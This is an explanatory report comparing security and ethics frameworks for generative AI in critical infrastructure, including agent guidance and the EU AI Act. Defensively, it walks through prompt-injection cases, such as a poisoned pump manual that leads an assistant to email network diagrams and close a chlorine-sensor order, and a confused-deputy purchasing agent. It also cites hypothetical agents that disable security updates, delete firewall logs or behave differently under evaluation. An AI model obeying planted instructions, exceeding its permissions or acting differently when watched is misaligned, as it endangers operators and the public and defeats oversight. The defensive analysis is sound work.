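# Frameworks for deploying generative AI securely and ethically in critical systems

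## Critical systems and the frameworks written for them

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would endanger lives, security or the economy, such as power, water, transport, health care and finance. Operators, the organisations that own or run these systems, have long used automation and statistical forecasting. They are now adopting generative AI, which produces new text, code, images or other content in response to a request. A utility might use it to summarise maintenance records, a hospital to draft clinical notes, and a transport company to translate between its control centre and its drivers.

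Governments, standards bodies and academics have written frameworks that set out what an organisation should do before and while it uses AI in critical systems. Most are voluntary. They call for security controls (technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack or failure), ethical review (a procedure for judging a planned use of AI by its effects on people) and human oversight, often with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. Whether operators follow these measures and whether the measures prevent harm are separate questions, and evidence on one is little help in answering the other. An operator can meet every requirement and still have an accident, and a careless operator can go years without one.

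### Plant equipment, office computers and the meaning of safety

A water company uses information technology (IT) for email, billing and records, and operational technology (OT) to monitor or control physical equipment. OT includes the sensors that read pressure in a main, the controller that opens a valve and the screens in the control room. A billing fault can lose money and frustrate people, but an OT fault can hurt someone because OT may be dosing chemicals, running a dam or directing traffic.

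Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps equipment from injuring people or damaging property when something fails. A typical product is a relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high. Security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it, usually against attackers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" on its own only to mean functional safety. The convention is worth adopting because people who work on AI use "safety" for almost anything that might go wrong with a model.

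An attacker who manipulates an AI model's data or software may be able to bypass a protection that keeps people alive, and CISA and its partners list this among the risks of bringing AI into OT. A model can also become dangerous without an attack. The agencies warn of drift, in which a model loses accuracy because the plant's processes have changed and the incoming data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Passwords and encryption do not prevent drift, so an operator needs both security and safety measures, and a framework that is strong on one may be weak on the other.

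### Predictive models, language models and agents

Industrial plants used machine learning well before they used chatbots. A predictive model learns from past data to estimate something specific, such as whether a pump's vibration resembles that of pumps that later broke. Engineers can count the model's errors by comparing its estimates with what then happened.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind most generative AI, has a much less narrowly defined task. It takes a prompt in ordinary language and builds a response piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of text. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. This variation suits a drafting assistant better than a plant. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a planning document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),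 lists deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements of critical infrastructure.

This way of producing text does not include checking whether the answer is true, so an LLM can produce a hallucination, a plausible but false output. For example, a reader cannot tell an invented torque setting from a real one by the text alone.

Prompt injection is a different weakness that requires an attacker. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An outsider can hide instructions in an email, web page or document that the model later reads, and the model may follow them as if its user had written them.

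Both weaknesses matter more once the model can act. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually an LLM, to plan and take actions through software tools without a person directing each step. It usually also has outside data sources, memory and a planning routine. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC (the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre) and five partner agencies give the example of an agent that monitors an inbox, reads a phishing email containing a malicious prompt, and downloads malware. If a chatbot misreads an email, it only displays incorrect text, which someone may still catch.

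Agents can also do damage while pursuing the goal they were given. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they force reboots. When several agents work together, one can pass a hallucination to the next as fact. ASD's ACSC and its partners present these as scenarios of what could happen, so they are not evidence of how often such failures occur.

### Where AI sits in an industrial network

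Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The December 2025 guidance maps AI uses onto these levels.

| Purdue level | What runs there | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones, and for spotting deviations |
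| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units | Small predictive models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room displays and the supervisory systems behind them | Mainly predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past plant readings, production management systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support staff decisions |
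| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | LLMs and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats and anomalies |

Predictive models, then, mostly work at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs mostly at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This separation gives some protection, because an LLM on the business network cannot move a valve unless a person acts on its output or somebody builds a connection to the lower levels.

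The agencies are describing typical practice, however, and do not require LLMs to stay at the top levels. Their entry for level 3 allows for AI that recommends actions to control-room staff, and they do not specify a predictive model for that use, so an LLM-based assistant could operate there. An LLM's output can also get from level 4 to level 1 without a network connection, as when a maintenance engineer asks a chatbot on an office laptop how to reset a protection relay and then walks over and follows the instructions.

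### The frameworks, their origins and their force

Seven frameworks matter most for generative AI in critical infrastructure, and only one of them is law.

The earliest infrastructure-specific guide covered here is the Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience's *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024). It turns a general national code on generative AI into suggestions for operators. Experts from BlackBerry, IBM and Thales Canada contributed, as did two government bodies. The suggestions follow the four functions of NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework (2023): govern (set policy and responsibilities), map (understand where AI is in use and what it could affect), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). The working group calls its guidelines "intentionally broad and non-prescriptive" and lets operators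 apply as many or as few as suit their industry and appetite for risk. This makes it hard to say what would count as following or breaching the guide.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. DHS consulted an advisory board of company chief executives and members of civil society, which it had set up in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. As the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises it, the framework divides the work among five roles:

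- providers of cloud and computing infrastructure
- AI developers
- owners and operators of critical infrastructure
- civil society
- the public sector

The DHS framework considers each role across five areas of responsibility: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying safely, and monitoring performance and impact. This division is useful because it doesn't make the operator responsible for everything. A water company cannot test an LLM for hidden failure modes as well as its developer can, so DHS assigns that testing to developers, while operators handle cybersecurity around the deployed system and are open with the public about its use.

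Morrison Foerster calls this framework the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. That seems generous, because the Canadian guide came out two months earlier and borrows heavily from earlier DHS guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Writing before Donald Trump's second inauguration, the firm thought the new administration might continue the effort, or that companies might make the recommendations an industry standard on their own. The framework was voluntary and came from an outgoing administration, so its influence depends largely on companies' willingness to use it.

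The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is the one written specifically for OT. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom produced it for owners and operators. It covers machine learning, LLMs and agents, and sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether a given OT use justifies it, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. These are recommendations, worded with "encourage" and "should", and the guidance carries no penalties.

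In May 2026, six agencies from the same group of governments, representing five countries, published the guidance on agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, but it covers agents in IT environments, which leaves agents in OT mainly to the December document. Their central advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. However, they also say at the start that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. If so, some organisations were already using agents in ways the guidance advises against when it was published.

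NIST is preparing a profile, its term for an application of the general AI Risk Management Framework to a particular setting. Sheh and Stanley published the concept note on 7 April 2026. They want the profile to guide operators towards specific risk-management practices and to help them tell suppliers what they need in terms a supplier can act on. In June 2026 the project page, NIST's *Concept Note*, had no draft profile to comment on, only the note and a sign-up for a community of interest. The note's examples of AI that operators may use include agents that respond autonomously to cyber incidents, with tested guardrails. A month after the note, two other US agencies co-wrote advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless the guardrails are meant to make incident response low-risk, and operators have no official answer on this yet.

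Radanliev, Santos and Ani (2025), in the peer-reviewed article *Generative AI cybersecurity and resilience*, propose a framework that divides responsible deployment into five stages: design, implementation, monitoring, compliance and feedback. They based it on a systematic literature review and on existing theories of technology adoption, cyber resilience and governance, and no regulator enforces it. They also report that organisations are adopting generative AI faster than their safeguards mature, and that "shadow" AI, meaning tools staff use without official approval, creates new risks. In the framework, feedback leads back to design, which is a sensible addition to guides that concentrate on purchase.

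The EU AI Act is a regulation that took effect in August 2024 and binds companies directly across the Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

| Framework | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the generative AI code for infrastructure entities | Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience | September 2024 | Operators, especially security, privacy, compliance and legal teams | None; voluntary |
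| Roles and Responsibilities Framework | US Department of Homeland Security | November 2024 | Cloud providers, AI developers, operators, civil society, public sector | None; voluntary |
| Generative AI lifecycle framework | Radanliev and colleagues | June 2025 | Organisations and policymakers concerned with national infrastructure | None; academic proposal |
| Principles for AI in OT | CISA and eight other agencies | December 2025 | Owners and operators | None; government guidance |
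| Critical infrastructure profile | NIST | Concept note, April 2026; no draft as of June 2026 | Operators and, through them, developers and suppliers | None; in preparation |
| Guidance on agents | ASD's ACSC and five other agencies | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | None; government guidance |
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force August 2024; amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Binding, with penalties |

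### When the EU AI Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. An operator that buys a tool is normally a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by the legislation in Annex I of the AI Act, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure, covers an AI system only if it is intended to be used as a safety component in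 managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Point 2 does not list hospitals or banks, although most definitions of critical infrastructure include them. Other parts of the Act apply to them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions medical devices under Annex I, and creditworthiness assessment and insurance pricing under other points of Annex III.

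Whether an AI system falls under point 2 therefore depends on whether it is a "safety component". Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the term, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text. Safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect its physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and the control of fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A data centre, for example, can run with a broken fire alarm. Components used only for cybersecurity are excluded, so an AI tool that monitors a grid's network for intruders is not a safety component, even if an intruder could do great damage.

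The European Union's July 2026 amendment rewrote the general definition. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph brings back into scope any of these systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

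Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the result as a narrower test. Generative AI is hard to classify under those two paragraphs. The provider determines the intended purpose, and a vendor of a control-room chatbot has an incentive to describe it as user assistance. Only the rule about failure could then make the chatbot high-risk, and someone has to decide whether a wrong answer "would endanger" anybody when a trained person has to act on it before it affects the equipment.

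The European Commission's draft guidelines mostly narrow the high-risk category further. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, draws three conditions from them, all of which a system must meet: the provider must intend it as a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the deployer must be a "critical entity", designated by national authorities under a separate directive on the resilience of such entities. Software that meets the first two conditions would therefore fall outside the category if deployed by a water supplier without that designation. Deployers need not tell an AI supplier that they hold the designation; they can instead require high-risk compliance in the purchase contract.

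McCann FitzGerald also lists the functions that the draft treats as protective. They include detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, detecting maintenance needs that directly threaten physical integrity, limiting harm or its consequences, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not count.

In *Critical Infrastructure*, its page of examples, the European Commission classifies a real-time translation tool as high-risk. The tool helps a control centre and its drivers, or drivers and passengers, understand each other, and so contributes to the safety of public transport. The Commission places AI-based interaction with a technical user guide for network maintenance outside the high-risk category, grouping it with trouble-ticket management and load prediction as ways to improve service in digital infrastructure.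 It does not specify the underlying technology in either case, but both are ordinary tasks for an LLM.

The contrast is defensible because a driver in traffic has no time to check a mistranslated instruction, whereas a technician can usually open the manual. Still, an invented maintenance step is the kind of error that LLMs make, and the Commission's short entry does not discuss it. The Commission also calls the translation tool "necessary" for staff to overcome language barriers, which fits poorly with recital 55's description of safety components as things the infrastructure can function without.

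The European Commission's electricity examples are harder to reconcile. It classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to monitor and support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It classes a system as not high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because that system only enriches the decision. An LLM that summarised alarms for control-room staff could plausibly fall into either category. The second example also gives considerable weight to the human check. The Commission is stricter about employment. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), its draft considers the system's actual influence on the decision, and a system may still be high-risk even if a human formally has the final say. It is not obvious why human review should count for less in recruitment than in grid control.

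These examples do not settle the law. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the amendment was final, and Legal 500 was still calling the guidance a draft on 12 November. Even final guidelines will not be binding. The Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

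### Dates, and systems already in use

The high-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, which includes critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI embedded in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The original date for the Annex III group was 2 August 2026. The European Union attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A company that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty, so without the standards it is less sure how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The new dates do not depend on when the remaining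 standards are published. Legal 500 stresses that the dates are fixed and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

The amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A system already in service before the relevant date stays outside the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption by type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same unchanged design are also exempt. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. An operator that installs a safety-related AI tool in the autumn of 2027 could run it for years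 without the high-risk duties. The exemption is probably more useful for a smart pressure sensor than for an LLM-based assistant, because suppliers often replace the models under such assistants, and that might count as a significant change.

Some duties apply before 2027, even to tools that will never be high-risk. Legal 500 notes that since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Union's amended wording does not require them to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Both duties apply to a maintenance chatbot that falls outside point 2.

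## Security controls the frameworks require

Many recommended security controls still apply to a maintenance chatbot that falls outside the EU's high-risk category. The fullest lists for critical infrastructure are in the OT guidance from CISA and its partners and the agent guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners. A control is "required" here if an operator would need it to follow this voluntary guidance. The agencies give reasons for their controls but don't measure how much each one helps. Independent measurements are more desirable because companies that sell network security products, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the December guidance.

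### Deciding whether to use AI

Before choosing an AI system for OT, an operator should compare it with other technologies and check whether an established tool would do the job. CISA and its partners want the comparison to cover security, performance, complexity, cost, safety and the operator's ability to maintain the system. AI usually adds hardware, software and connections, each of which can give attackers another way in. For repetitive work, ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest cutting back or dropping the process as an alternative to automating it.

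The December guidance illustrates the decision with a fictional operator whose industrial generators break down too often. The operator considers an AI system that would predict failures from sensor readings and maintenance records, and sets these targets:

- warning of a potential failure 30 days ahead
- 25% less downtime
- 15% lower maintenance costs
- a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard score that combines a machine's availability, speed and quality of output
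- data collection that stays within 80% of network bandwidth
- false alarms that are rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them

Numbers like these let operators compare AI with simpler tools. If a fixed vibration alarm would also cut downtime by 25%, the operator has little reason to buy a predictive model. But the only risk the agencies name in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure is surely worse, because the generator then stops without warning. The agencies also give no number for "rare", although they say elsewhere that operators should know a system's rates of false alarms and missed events.

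Targets are harder to set for an LLM because someone who knows the equipment has to read a sample of its answers and mark the errors. The agencies are fairly firm, however, that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### Supplier terms and bills of materials

An operator can build an AI system, buy one, or pay a supplier to adapt one. It may also acquire AI without setting out to, since some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to negotiate contracts that cover:

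- what the AI features do, and how the operator can switch them off
- where the supplier hosts the model
- whether the product can run on the operator's premises, without a constant link to the supplier's cloud
- whether the supplier may train models on the operator's data, and where it stores that data
- notice when the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

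The duty to give notice is broader than ordinary vulnerability disclosure, which deals with flaws that an attacker could exploit. For example, if a supplier learns from one customer that its assistant confuses two models of pump, every other customer with those pumps needs to know, even though no attacker is involved.

The agencies also recommend asking for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside a product. When researchers find a flaw in widely used code, an operator can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain it. SBOMs are less informative about AI, because the minimum contents are the same as for any other software, and a buyer cannot learn how a model behaves from a list of components. A G7 working group has discussed what else an SBOM for AI might include.

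CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, covers OT security in general. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and checking every request for access, including those from internal addresses. The guidance notes that older equipment often has no SBOM, and suggests judging the supplier instead by its SBOMs for other products and its record of handling vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable fallback, though the operator learns about the supplier's habits and little about the device.

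Agents add a supply chain risk because they can load new tools and software packages while running, so a check at purchase may not cover what they later use. Attackers can publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted components.

### Engineering data and plant readings

CISA and its partners count network diagrams, equipment inventories, control logic and safety documentation among the plant data that stays useful to an attacker for years. An August 2026 US advisory, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, described intruders who used AI-generated scripts to get into industrial controllers. Their tools could read the controllers' configuration and logic, and the issuing agencies believed the intruders were preparing for later disruption.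 An assistant that can search a utility's engineering files could give an intruder similar information with much less effort.

Live readings such as pressure and temperature normally lose their value quickly, but if a supplier trains a model on them, the model may retain patterns from the data for much longer. Gathering readings from many sites in one place also creates a more attractive target for attackers.

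The agencies advise operators to keep sensitive data away from AI models, especially externally hosted ones. Operators should also know who can see the data and which country's laws bind the supplier. Data loss prevention software can inspect prompts and outputs for material that should not leave the organisation. These controls make an assistant less useful, since it can answer fewer questions about a site if it cannot read the site's diagrams.

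### Pushing data out of the plant network

CISA and its partners prefer a "push-based" design for giving an AI system on the business network access to plant readings. A computer inside the OT network sends copies of the readings to a store outside it, and the AI reads from that store. The alternative is to let the AI log in to a database inside the OT network, which requires keeping an inbound path open. With the push-based design, an attacker who takes over the AI can reach the copied readings but has no standing connection into the plant.

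Firewalls can enforce this one-way flow, but they depend on rules that somebody can get wrong. In the zero trust guidance, CISA also lists data diodes, hardware devices that let traffic pass in only one direction. The guidance adds other concrete requirements for network segmentation, the practice of dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest:

- The operator should not connect its IT and OT identity systems. Otherwise a password stolen in the office may open the plant.
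- Remote users should enter through a jump host, a specially protected computer that serves as the only way in and asks for a second proof of identity.
- Each segment should be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks.

In a push-based design, the copied data is always somewhat out of date, and the AI cannot adjust equipment, which rules out some uses that an operator might want. The design also does not prevent a person from acting on the AI's bad advice in the plant.

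### Testing, logging and incident response

Testing should start in cheap, artificial settings and become more realistic and expensive. CISA and its partners recommend starting with infrastructure built for testing, where staff can find obvious faults quickly, then moving to more realistic equipment that is not in service, including real controllers connected to a simulated process. The system should go into production only after "sufficient testing" on that equipment, and testing continues in production. Among other things, staff check whether the AI responds fast enough and works with existing equipment.

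The operator still decides how much testing is sufficient. In its advice on software patches, CISA acknowledges that a separate test environment may cost too much and suggests asking suppliers how they test. A supplier's tests are a weaker substitute because they do not use the operator's own configuration. Agents are even harder to test. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that small changes in wording can change evaluation results, and that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. Staged testing is therefore likely to provide more information about an AI system's speed and compatibility than about what an agent will do in untested situations.

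Logs help staff detect trouble and reconstruct it afterwards. An operator should record the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. For agents, the log should also cover tool use, permission changes and actions taken. Agents produce long, repetitive records, which can make useful signals hard to find. Old OT devices have the reverse problem and record very little.

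An intruder who can edit a system's logs can hide their activity. In a November 2026 alert, CISA recommended keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The alert was about attackers who use AI agents, but the measure protects equally well against an operator's own agent.

An incident plan should include steps for handling attacks on the AI and failures that no attacker caused, including how to bypass or replace the system. In its zero trust guidance, CISA advises reviewing the plan at least every quarter and testing it at least once a year. CISA also wants the plan to specify when staff should disconnect a system and who is authorized in advance to do so. For example, signs of an intruder on a safety network may justify shutting down the plant, but an infected engineering workstation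 with no network connection may not.

NIST has not yet adapted its incident-response guidance to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to cover cyberattacks involving AI in one part and possibly misuse and malfunction in another. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. US agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI, which affects searches for these documents. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* traces the change to a September 2026 executive order.

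### Five groups of agent risks

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups and give a hypothetical scenario for each.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker assumes its identity | An attacker misuses a purchasing agent's broad access |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A customer-support agent relies on old permission decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components |
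| Behaviour | An agent acts in unexpected or harmful ways, or an attacker manipulates it | A patching agent obeys an insider's request to "clean up" firewall logs and deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing one another unclear tasks until computing resources run short, then accept false outputs as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their fragmented logs do not show which one erred |

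The groups overlap. For example, the patching agent's obedience is a behaviour problem, but it could delete the logs only because it had broad write access, which is a privilege problem. The list is therefore more useful for guiding a design review than for counting incidents.

The purchasing scenario shows how several weaknesses combine into what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its powers:

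1. An organisation deploys an agent to handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews the agent's permissions once, at deployment.
3. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and stop questioning them.
4. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses.
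5. Through that tool, the attacker sends carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have touched directly.
6. The logs record every action under the agent's trusted identity, so nothing looks wrong and detection comes late.

The attacker never needs the finance system's password, because the agent is authorized to approve payments and so passes the system's permission check.

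### Identity, permissions and isolation

The May 2026 guidance contains several controls that would interrupt this sequence, each at a different point.

Every agent should have its own cryptographic identity, a set of keys or certificates that it shares with no other agent or person. When an agent contacts a service, each side proves its identity to the other. The operator keeps a registry of approved agents and refuses any not on it. These controls defeat impersonation and make the logs easier to interpret. They would not have stopped the purchasing fraud, because the agent in that case was the approved agent.

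Least privilege, giving a user or program only the access required for its task, would have helped much more. An attacker who takes over a purchasing agent can do less damage if the agent can prepare payments but not approve them. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents must not be able to change their own privileges. They also recommend dividing work among agents with separate roles, so that one agent reads outside material and a different one acts.

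Short-lived credentials expire when the job is finished, so a stolen one soon stops working. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one.

A central service checks each request against the current rules and allows or refuses it, replacing the single review at deployment. To stop a confused deputy, the service has to consider both which agent is making the request and who is behind it. The agencies recommend verifying the caller's identity against groups of users or agents, which partly meets this need.

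An allow list restricts the agent to approved versions of approved tools. This keeps out lookalike tools, but the attacker in the scenario compromised a tool the organisation had already accepted. The agencies therefore want operators to verify listed tools regularly.

Isolation limits the damage when the other controls fail. The operator puts high-risk agents in separate parts of the network and prevents them from writing to the logs. The agencies also recommend filters that look for prompt injection, although they expect such input controls to mitigate the risks only partially. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions.

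In NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework and note what AI changes. They want a human to be responsible for an AI system's actions and organisations to update AI policies more often than other policies. They also assign each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). For securing AI systems, frequent policy updates get a 1 and clear roles and responsibilities get a 3. This order is surprising, since somebody has to be responsible for making the updates, but Megas and colleagues say that the rankings are subjective and that 3 does not mean unimportant.

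The profile was a preliminary draft, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The agency's "control overlays" may provide more detailed help by adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. In early 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on an outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

### A water utility adds an assistant

Suppose a water utility wants an LLM assistant to read equipment manuals and draft work orders for maintenance crews. The assistant runs on the business network and creates the drafts through the maintenance software, so it counts as an agent, though a limited one.

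In the quickest design, a maintenance planner connects a cloud-based assistant using their own login. The assistant can then search all the engineering files, query the plant's database of past readings, send email, and create, approve or close work orders.

An attacker sends the utility a "revised" pump manual containing hidden instructions, and a clerk files it with the others. Weeks later, the planner asks the AI assistant for a work order to service that pump. The assistant reads the manual and follows the hidden instructions. It emails the network diagrams to an outside address and closes an open order to recalibrate a chlorine sensor, and both actions are logged as the planner's.

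The next table compares this design with one that follows the guidance. None of the documents gives prices for the controls, so the last column gives the kind of cost to expect.

| Control | Before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on need | The utility buys after a demonstration | Staff compare the assistant with ordinary search and work-order templates | Staff time, and perhaps the end of the project |
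| Supplier terms | Standard contract | Terms on hosting, training data, notice of bad advice and an off switch | Legal work; fewer willing suppliers |
| Engineering data | Access to all files | Access to manuals and maintenance procedures only | Sorting the files; fewer site-specific answers |
| Network design | Standing access to the plant database | A server in the plant pushes out running hours and fault codes each night | Equipment and upkeep; readings up to a day old |
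| Testing | Trial on live work orders | Trial on past jobs in a copy of the software, then at one site | Engineers' time to mark drafts, again after each model change |
| Identity | The planner's login | The assistant's own certificate | Issuing, renewing and revoking keys |
| Least privilege | Can approve and close orders and send email | Can only create drafts | Staff do the remaining steps |
| Credentials and authorisation | Permanent password, one check at login | Access expires after each job; a service checks every request | Another system to run; drafting stops if it fails |
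| Allow list | Any available add-on | Two tools, for searching manuals and creating drafts | Slower addition of features |
| Isolation | Shares a server with other office software | Runs separately, without access to other systems | Extra computing and administration |
| Logging and incident response | Entries under the planner's name; no plan | Separate logs that the assistant cannot alter; a rehearsed plan for switching it off | Storage, review and drills |

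In the second design, the same poisoned manual can do far less damage because the assistant has no access to email or network diagrams and cannot close the order for the chlorine sensor. The hidden text can still corrupt the draft, for example by removing the instruction to disconnect the pump from its power supply before opening it. An ordinary hallucination could also omit that instruction. The permission controls limit the effects of bad outputs but do not make them less frequent, so the crew's safety still depends on whoever checks the draft.

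The full list is a lot of work for a small utility. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, describes a water utility with 900 employees and one IT person who covers everything from email to the plant's controllers. He is giving a security industry opinion about defence against outside attackers, but the staffing problem would apply equally to the controls in the table.

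Some of the most effective measures in this example are also among the cheapest. Denying the AI system access to email, network diagrams and the power to approve or close orders is mostly a matter of configuration, and it blocks both harmful actions. A utility with little staff time would do well to start there. If it cannot manage that, manuals with a good search function may be the better purchase.

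### Differences between the documents

The two main documents view AI differently. ASD's ACSC and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within established cybersecurity frameworks. CISA and its partners also recommend using existing frameworks, but they warn that current international AI standards are broadly aligned to IT environments. The difference would matter a great deal for an AI system that adjusted pumps, but it matters little for the water utility's assistant, which runs on the business network.

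The December guidance lists other difficulties that help explain why the standards fit IT better than OT. OT can have strict timing requirements that an AI system may not meet. Much of the equipment is old and lacks standard data formats. AI may also not meet the safety certification that plants require, and its decisions can be hard to explain to an auditor. The agencies name three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute as leading AI security standards, but leave each operator to work out how far they apply to its plant.

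The documents also differ on what should happen when a security check fails. The agent guidance denies access to any agent without a valid, registered key, but under the zero trust guidance, security must not stop the plant. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", and it often prefers digital signatures to full encryption within OT because an expired certificate then need not halt operations. An operator can follow both by reserving emergency accounts for people and letting agents stop when a check fails, but only if the plant can run without the agents.

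Updates cause another conflict. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining AI models with new plant data. The zero trust guidance calls for engineering, safety and operational reviews of every change in OT, with a full backup before and after, and acknowledges that this is slower than in IT. Suppliers of cloud-based LLMs may change their models faster than operators can review them, so an operator that wants to use such a model and still review every change would need a contract that lets it stay on a tested version.

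ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend agents only for "low-risk" tasks, and deciding what counts as low-risk is the hardest judgement left to operators. The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, but set no thresholds. Drafting a work order looks low-risk because a draft changes nothing by itself, but a utility still has to decide whether an assistant that drafts orders to repaint a fence should also draft orders to service a chlorine dosing pump.

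## Ethical review the frameworks require

An assistant that schedules repairs could satisfy every security control and still put the same neighbourhood last each time. Ethical review is meant to catch this, and the frameworks use the term for three different activities.

An organisation can state principles, for example that its AI will be fair, but this is easy to do and commits nobody to a particular action. Before deployment, it can assess whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and what would reduce the harm. It can also give someone the authority to refuse a use or to stop one that is already running. Without that authority, the project may go ahead without anyone acting on the assessment.

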